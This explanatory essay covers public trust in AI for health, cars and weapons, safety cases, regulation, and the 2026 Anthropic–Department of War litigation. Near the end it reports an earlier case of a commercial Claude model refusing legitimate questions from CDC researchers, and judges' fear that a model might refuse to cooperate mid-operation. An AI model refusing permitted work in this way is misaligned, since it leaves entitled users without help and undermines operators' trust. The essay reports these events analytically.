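The most important figure for safety in the KFF poll is the 16% of all adults who had used AI to help them decide whether to seek medical care. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people made that decision no better with a chatbot than without one. KFF also found that 42% of those who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor. Many may not have needed to, but a survey can't show which of them needed to see one.

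In a second poll that May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of 2,480 adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Adults also seem to have become more confident that they can tell true from false in what chatbots tell them. In 2024, KFF reported that 56% were not confident they could. In 2026, when KFF asked specifically about health information, 44% were not confident. Among monthly users, 69% were confident. Bean's participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out a chatbot's relevant suggestions, so some of this confidence is probably misplaced.

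### The developer's own figures

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, and Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) gives the company's weekly figure as more than 230 million. These counts come from conversations, so they don't depend on people's memories. But they include questions about insurance and bills, and they don't show how many people were in danger.

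OpenAI also says that three in five American adults had used AI for their health or healthcare in the past three months. That is nearly twice KFF's figure, for a period only a quarter as long. The wording may explain part of the difference, because "healthcare" can include an insurance claim. The sample may explain more. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes the survey behind the report as one of ChatGPT users, who are more likely than other adults to have asked AI about their health.

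The report adds that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. A clinic open for those hours on weekdays is closed for 73% of the week, which makes the figure less striking, though people sleep through much of that time. The report also counts about 580,000 health messages a week from places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital, which is better evidence of an unmet need. OpenAI has an interest in showing a need for its product, and the same report asks for clearer rules on consumer medical devices that use AI. Still, the answers about cost and access in KFF's survey also point to an unmet need.

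### Physicians

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The survey asked about "augmented intelligence", the AMA's preferred name for AI. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* describes the 81% as "awareness or use", which would be a much weaker claim. Participation was voluntary, so doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

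Physicians mostly use AI for tasks that don't put it in charge of anyone's safety. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* lists summarising research and writing clinical notes as the most common uses. Figures for total use can therefore be misleading. In earlier AMA surveys, which OpenAI cites, the share of physicians using AI for anything rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, while the share using it to help with diagnosis rose from 11% to 12%.

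HIT Consultant reports that 88% of physicians were concerned about losing skills. Nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a doctor. Many patients do so anyway, and 28% of the AI users KFF surveyed said a major reason was that they got their results before they could discuss them with anyone.

### Cars and weapons

Americans trust self-driving cars far less than health chatbots. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, interviewed more than 1,000 drivers in January 2025. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that 13% of them would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier. The share who were afraid fell from 66% to 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

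In AAA Idaho's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*, a spokesman points out that most people have never seen a fully autonomous vehicle. Their fear is therefore weak evidence about the safety of any particular car, including Waymo's, which had a low rate of injury crashes by then. Asking people whether they would ride in such a car also leaves out the risk to pedestrians, who have no choice about being near one.

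The best-known international survey about weapons dates from late 2020, when the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 28 countries about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. Of those surveyed, 61% opposed their use and 21% supported it. Most opponents said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line. That objection would apply even to an accurate weapon, so the result measures moral acceptance more than trust in the technology.

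### How people judge whether an AI is trustworthy

People can't observe directly how trustworthy a system is. In the model proposed by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, they infer it from *cues*, which are pieces of evidence such as a test result, a company logo or a colleague's opinion. The model adapts psychological theories of how people judge one another's personalities. A person's impression will match the system's actual trustworthiness only if the cues meet four conditions:

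| Condition | How it can fail for someone asking a chatbot about chest pain |
|---|---|
| **Relevance:** the cue is related to how trustworthy the system is | The chatbot is friendly, but a bad chatbot could be just as friendly |
| **Availability:** the person can get the cue | Nobody has published how often the chatbot misses heart attacks |
| **Detection:** the person notices the cue | A warning about emergencies is behind a link they don't open |
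| **Utilisation:** the person gives the cue the right weight | Three good answers about colds impress them more than a large trial |

The last example reflects research that Schlicker and colleagues cite, in which a few personal experiences influenced laypeople more than large-scale tests did. This may help explain why KFF's users and non-users disagree so sharply, since users have seen answers that seemed sensible, while non-users may know chatbots mainly from the news. Neither group is likely to know how often a chatbot misses an emergency. Carson and colleagues add that AI companies disclose little about their training data, so even a careful user can't check whether a model learned from good medical sources.

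Many of the cues people use to judge whether to trust AI are second-hand. A developer tests a system and reports the results to a certifier, whose label reassures a hospital, which then reassures its nurses. If the developer reports only overall accuracy, the certifier may not learn how many sick patients the system misses, in which case the hospital and its nurses won't either. A headline that 69% of users trust AI can also become a cue, and persuade people who know nothing else about AI.

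In the model, actual trustworthiness also depends on the person deciding whether to trust the system. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two people who both want a skin cancer tool to be right 90% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets that standard only for the person with light skin. A survey that asks both whether they trust healthcare AI will not reveal this difference.

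If trustworthiness is relative to a person's standards, people can make a system more trustworthy by expecting less of it, which is a problem for safety. That may be fine for film recommendations, but lowering expectations of a hospital ward alarm doesn't reduce the number of patients it misses. The standard has to be based on the harm that errors cause. The model is theoretical, and the paper reports no new experiment to test it, although its account of misleading cues fits existing research well.

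### Warm and fluent answers

Fluency is one cue that has lost much of its relevance. A person who can explain heart disease clearly has usually studied it, so a clear explanation is a reasonable sign of knowledge. But a language model, as Carson and colleagues explain, produces text by predicting likely words, and it can write a false statement as smoothly as a true one. If a chatbot tells someone that their chest pain is probably heartburn, they can learn almost nothing from its calm, well-organised prose about whether the answer is right.

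Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, tested how apparent goodwill affects trust. They gave 400 Americans 10 tokens each, worth a penny per token. Participants could send any number to another player, the researchers tripled the amount, and the other player could return any part of it or nothing. Participants read a short description of this player as a human or an AI, as a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent who wants what's best for themselves, and as having a skill of 10 or 1 out of 10.

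People sent the AI an average of 6.3 tokens when it was described as warm and 3.5 when it was described as cold. Skill mattered much less. Across human and AI players, people sent 5.6 tokens to skilled players and 4.9 to unskilled ones.

In this game, the other player's intentions decide whether any money comes back and skill hardly matters, so the result doesn't prove that people are foolish to prefer kindness to competence. In an emergency, a chatbot's apparent goodwill is no help if it can't recognise a heart attack. It is more worrying that one sentence, which any developer could write and participants couldn't check, raised trust in the AI by about 80%. Samson and Zaleskiewicz recommend making AI seem warmer so that people trust it more, but a warmer tone doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers.

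Trust can still change how many people die, because people who trust advice are more likely to follow it. The invented chatbot above tells 80 of 100 people with an emergency to go to hospital. Suppose only half of the 100 follow its advice, and the rest act as they would have without it. If 60% would have gone anyway, 70 people go. If a warmer tone persuades 80% to follow the advice, 76 go. But if 90% would have gone anyway, the warmer tone reduces the number from 85 to 82. Extra trust therefore helps people when the advice is better than their own judgment and harms them when it is worse, so a developer needs to know which is true before making a chatbot more persuasive.

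### Why public acceptance still matters

A hospital or a government can use surveys to learn what people expect from AI, what they are willing to try and where they can't get care, but not whether a system deserves trust. Next month's poll would probably look the same even if a software update doubled the number of emergencies a chatbot missed.

Decisions about deployment should still consider acceptance, partly because a good system may not help if people don't accept it. Even a safe alarm can't protect patients if nurses silence it, and patients who distrust a chatbot may not tell it about an important symptom. A public backlash can also delay a technology that would have saved lives, as Kalra feared for automated cars.

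The other reason is that many people exposed to a system never chose it. Van de Poel's conditions give them a say in place of individual consent, and surveys are one way to learn their views. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. According to Fierce Healthcare, physicians frequently named proof of safety and effectiveness as something they needed before using more AI, and 85% wanted a say in whether their practice adopted it.

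A hospital whose staff distrust a good alarm could publish how many emergencies the alarm misses and which patients it misses most often, and let nurses test it themselves, as Wood's handlers would. This would be better than trying to win the staff over with a friendlier screen. If the alarm turned out to be worse than the hospital believed, the nurses would then have good reason to keep distrusting it.

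## Safety cases and the legal conditions for deployment

Publishing an alarm's misses informs nurses, but the hospital still has to decide whether its evidence as a whole justifies using the alarm. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it. Its writers state a claim, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and its nuclear and railway industries also use them.

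Safety cases combine different kinds of evidence because each leaves gaps that another can fill. Testing hospital software that warns of emergencies on old patient records can show how often it misses one, but not what a nurse does when it gives no warning. Simulated shifts can fill that gap, though they can't show how often the software will fail on a real ward. Accident investigations suggest which failures to look for, and records kept after launch show whether the predictions made before launch were right.

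### A short safety case for the ward alarm

Suppose nurses on a hospital's surgical wards now fail to notice 100 of every 1,000 emergencies in time. The hospital's main claim is that, with the alarm, they will miss no more than 75.

The claim holds only under stated operating conditions: adult patients on these wards, no more than eight to a nurse, rounds every two hours, and one named version of the software. The hospital then lists the hazards. The alarm may stay silent while a patient gets worse, or sound so often for healthy patients that nurses stop responding. Nurses may hurry their rounds because they rely on the alarm. A sensor or the network may fail without anyone noticing. Each hazard needs at least one sub-claim that deals with it.

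| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | The alarm sounds in time for at least 850 of 1,000 emergencies | A trial run on these wards with the ratings hidden from staff | Few patients in the trial took beta-blockers |
| The nurse | She can recognise a deteriorating patient unaided and has time for her rounds | Assessments without the alarm; records of who was on duty each night | Her skills may fade over several years |
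| Nurse and alarm, when it sounds | She examines the patient in time in 99% of emergencies | Simulated night shifts with a realistic number of false alarms | Months of false alarms may slow her response |
| Nurse and alarm, when it is silent | She notices at least 60% of the emergencies it misses | Joint activity testing, in which the alarm sometimes fails on purpose | She may watch more closely because she knows it is a test |
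| The equipment | If readings stop, her handset warns her within a minute | Engineers disconnect the sensors and the network | A fault may repeat the last normal reading |

If every sub-claim is true, nurses miss at most 60 (40%) of the 150 emergencies for which the alarm is silent and 8.5 (1%) of the other 850. The total is at most 68.5, which is within the limit of 75.

The same arithmetic shows how much each doubt matters. If the alarm misses 200 emergencies instead of 150, nurses overlook 88 emergencies in total. If it misses 150 but nurses notice only half of those, they overlook 83.5. Either mistake alone defeats the hospital's claim, although the wards would still be safer than before. If the hospital is wrong about both, nurses overlook 108, and the alarm has made the wards more dangerous. The two mistakes could easily occur together, because some patients' emergencies are hard for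 both the alarm and the nurses to recognise.

Small doubts also add up. A hospital that is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims may be only 75% sure that all of them are true, because the five 5% doubts total 25% if they don't overlap. A long safety case can therefore be weaker than it looks, even if each claim in it is convincing.

### Guarding an AI that nobody fully understands

The sub-claim about the AI is often the hardest to support. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways to make a system dependable. Engineers can avoid faults by designing and checking the system thoroughly, tolerate faults by catching errors before they do harm, or manage failures so that they are safe and recoverable. Makers of critical software have relied mainly on avoiding faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands machine learning well enough to make this the main strategy for it, and they regard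 proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative.

Their own approach, which they call the dependability perspective, uses simpler parts to guard the AI. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to make the AI itself safe through careful training, built-in restrictions and automated checks. Most writers on trust use "trustworthiness" more broadly. They complain that people who take the second approach often don't realistically assess how much harm is possible and how much confidence that demands. But they accept that both approaches have merit and that real systems fall somewhere between them.

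A guarded ward alarm could have several layers. A trained model rates each patient, a fixed rule sounds the alarm if oxygen or blood pressure falls below a set level, and a separate program checks that readings are still arriving. The nurses' rounds are the last layer. The hospital could claim as little as possible for the AI by assuming that the model catches nobody. If the fixed rules and the rounds would together miss 90 of 1,000 emergencies, the hospital can promise that figure and treat any improvement from the model as a bonus. The model doesn't affect how the fixed rules work, but nurses who trust it may make fewer rounds, in which case the figure would no longer hold.

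Guards also need a safe state to fall back on. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train that stops when it fails. A patient alarm that fails cannot safely go silent, because nurses also hear silence when every patient is well. Its designers have to make the failure visible, for instance with a message that monitoring has stopped and nurses must check each patient in person.

This approach works less well when the guard needs AI to perceive the world, as in a car that must recognise pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several differently built systems and assessing perception separately for each narrow range of operating conditions. Conversation is even harder to guard, because engineers can catch only errors they can define. For example, a rule that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital would not help the asthma patients whom ChatGPT Health told to wait.

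Drawing the system's boundary too narrowly can also hide hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who analysed both an AI that monitored drug prescriptions and the people and institutions around it, and found hazards nobody had recognised.

### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

People who set out to show that a system is safe may find only the evidence they are looking for. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel touched a hot air pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

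Nancy Leveson, who studied the Therac-25 accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. She wanted analysts to try to show that a system is dangerous rather than that it is safe.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the same bias can affect a test plan or a checklist, and that a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack. Bloomfield and Rushby tell writers to record each doubt that could defeat a claim, then either answer it or admit that it remains. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases".

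The reply is persuasive only if someone independent looks for the doubts and can delay the launch. An alarm's supplier could fill the last column of the table with objections it has already answered. A hospital could test its reviewers by planting a serious flaw in a draft and seeing whether they find it. There is little controlled evidence on whether safety cases make an industry safer, so a hospital shouldn't treat a well-written one as a substitute for measurements.

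### What the law requires in four fields

Regulators ask for very different things before a system can put lives at risk, and most don't ask for a safety case by name.

| Field | Who judges before use | Must anyone test people and machine together? | What escapes this review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | The FDA | Often, but mainly for usability; some imaging software needs tests with readers | Some decision support; software that its maker does not offer for a medical purpose |
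| Civil aviation | Aviation authorities, which may delegate checks to manufacturers | Yes, with test pilots and simulators | Many small drones; older designs escape some newer rules |
| Automated cars, US | Manufacturers; some states also issue permits | No federal requirement | The software's driving ability; driver assistance |
| Automated cars, Britain | The government | The handover to a human driver must be safe | Driver assistance, which needs only ordinary vehicle approval |
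| Weapons, US | The defence department | Yes, under its own policy | Senior officials need not review some defensive weapons or AI that only recommends targets |

### Medical devices and health chatbots

The FDA sets the strictest requirements for the riskiest devices, whose makers usually have to provide clinical evidence. The maker of a moderate-risk device can usually get clearance by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions of safety or make the device less safe or effective.

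Small differences can add up when each device resembles the one before it. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues reported in 2023 that more than a third of the AI devices they traced descended from devices without AI. An alarm based on a trained model might reach the market because it resembles a points table, although the two could miss different patients.

A maker needs new FDA clearance for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the maker first decides whether a change meets that standard. Since 2022 the law has also allowed makers to submit a plan for future updates, including how they will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, updates that follow it need no new application. This is a sensible way to handle frequent updates if the tests cover the patients whom the old version served well.

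For devices that could seriously hurt someone if used wrongly, the FDA recommends usability tests with at least 15 people from each group of users. If 15 nurses all use an alarm correctly, the rule of three implies that nearly one in five nurses could still use it wrongly. Such tests show whether people can operate a device, not whether they notice when its advice is wrong. For software that marks suspected tumours, the FDA often expects a study of how radiologists perform with and without it, which is much closer to testing the radiologist and the software together.

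In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as medical devices. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on those recommendations. The FDA loosened its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026. The ward alarm would probably not qualify, because it analyses a continuous stream of measurements.

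The exemption is based on the assumption that a professional who can see the reasons for a recommendation can judge it. In Jabbour's study, clinicians saw which parts of an X-ray had influenced a biased model, but the model still misled them. Software can therefore meet the legal requirement that professionals be able to review its recommendations, even if their review doesn't protect patients from its errors.

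General-purpose chatbots escape FDA device regulation in a different way. American law defines a medical device largely by its maker's intended use, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet KFF's poll found that people use AI to help them decide whether to seek care. The exemption for decision support does not cover advice to patients, so a company would normally have to satisfy the FDA before selling the same model as a tool for diagnosing them. A disclaimer doesn't fully settle whether a product is a medical device, because the agency can also consider how the company designs and promotes it.

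A safety case would have to start from what people do with the chatbot. Its main claim might be that people with an emergency seek help at least as often as they would without the chatbot. To support this, the developer would need a trial like Bean's with the current model, a check of each safeguard in the finished product, and a way to learn what happened to users afterwards. No American rule generally requires this before a chatbot reaches the public, even though far more people may use it than any ward alarm.

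### Aircraft and cars

Aviation authorities have to approve the design of an airliner before it carries passengers. For the most critical software, developers must trace the code back to written requirements and test each decision in it. A trained model doesn't fit this method, because nobody writes a requirement for each of its parameters. In late 2025, the European regulator was still consulting on how to assess machine learning.

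The rules also require flight-deck equipment that a trained crew can use safely, even when they make mistakes, but Boeing's tests with pilots did not reveal the danger of MCAS on the 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and it approved the aircraft as a change to a design from 1967. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated work and told it to require realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond.

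An American car needs no such approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well an automated driver drives. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if it finds a defect, as it has with driver assistance, but by then the cars are on the road. A voluntary standard, UL 4600, describes how to write a safety case for an automated vehicle. Some states, including California, require permits.

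Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be approved in advance. The government will authorise a car only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles for this decision must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a better standard than the average driver, but regulators still have to find a way to measure it.

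If the car needs a person to take over, it must give them a warning they can notice and enough time to respond. The person is generally not liable for how the car drives until that time runs out. Britain has therefore removed the moral crumple zone from cars it authorises as self-driving, but not from driver assistance, where the person remains responsible throughout. The government planned to put the full system into operation in the second half of 2027.

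### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which covers many fields, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment, or if it is a safety component of such a product. The Act also lists high-risk purposes, including the triage of emergency patients. A chatbot will usually not be classed as high-risk if its provider does not intend it for any of these purposes.

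Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documents and logs, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also complete a formal assessment before sale, which they can carry out themselves for many of the listed purposes. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

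The Act requires designs that help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But awareness is a weak safeguard, since Holbrook's participants followed a robot that had warned them it could be wrong. The Act sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors an overseer must catch, so a provider could formally comply without measuring how many are caught.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 for listed purposes and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. In the meantime, an alarm that counts as a medical device must still meet existing medical device law. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes.

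### Weapons

The US Department of Defense judges its own autonomous weapons under *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which covers them from design to use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires tests of hardware and software and an interface that trained operators readily understand. Operators and commanders must also be trained in what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. These requirements come closer to assessing the joint human-machine system than most rules for cars or medical software do.

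Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt, as are certain supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado appears to fit the second exemption. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review if the military need is urgent. In an older report, Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement that every programme until then had either not needed the review or received a waiver.

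AI that recommends targets for a person to approve also falls outside the senior review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the whole chain from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system. This would close a gap similar to the one for decision support in medicine. Holbrook's drone operators made the final decision themselves, but they changed most of the identifications that a robot disputed, even though its advice was random.

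In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, ordered its staff to speed up the adoption of AI. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of public release and listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". He also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. That power could in principle extend to the weapons directive, which he did not mention, because the directive is a policy and not a statute. Thirty days may be enough to run thousands of automated tests, but probably not to learn how operators respond when a new model is wrong.

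That June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and an annual review. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use human judgment. A Senate committee has backed a bill that would write the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. HFES's proposed ban on unvalidated AI in critical work would go further.

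NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts may be accurate, since the official was describing the present.

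### Anthropic and the Department of War

The question of who decides whether an AI is reliable enough for a weapon reached the courts in 2026. The military had been using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

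Anthropic's chief executive defended the refusal partly on safety grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the department had not taken up Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable.

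Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. He later told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. Anthropic stressed in its statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

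Each side had a reasonable safety argument. A developer may know weaknesses that a customer doesn't, just as a drug company has to say who must not take its product. But the department knows its missions better than a developer does, and soldiers could die if a system they depended on would not work or if they had to wait for a supplier's permission. Neither Amodei's statement nor the four-page memo gives an error rate for Claude in autonomous weapons, so neither contains the evidence a safety case would need.

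The restriction also offered limited protection because it was only a contract term. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the department used Claude.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations.

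In the California case, Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military uses it, by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with people's. The government withdrew its claim that Anthropic had secret access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument, that it could not trust the company because of what it called Anthropic's hostility in the press, doesn't show that the model performs badly.

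On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court also found that the designation did not meet the first law's definition, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the second law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it requires no malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges found the department's fear of deaths reasonable if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. They relied partly on an earlier case in which a commercial version of Claude had refused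 questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

During the hearing in May, a judge in the majority worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The concern is fair, but it also supports Anthropic's view that such a model shouldn't choose targets by itself. Replacing Claude with another language model wouldn't remove the problem. OpenAI says its defence contracts also bar using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

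On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. No decision had been reported by the start of December 2026. At that point, the California ruling blocked the broader ban, but the department could still exclude Claude from its own contracts under the second law.
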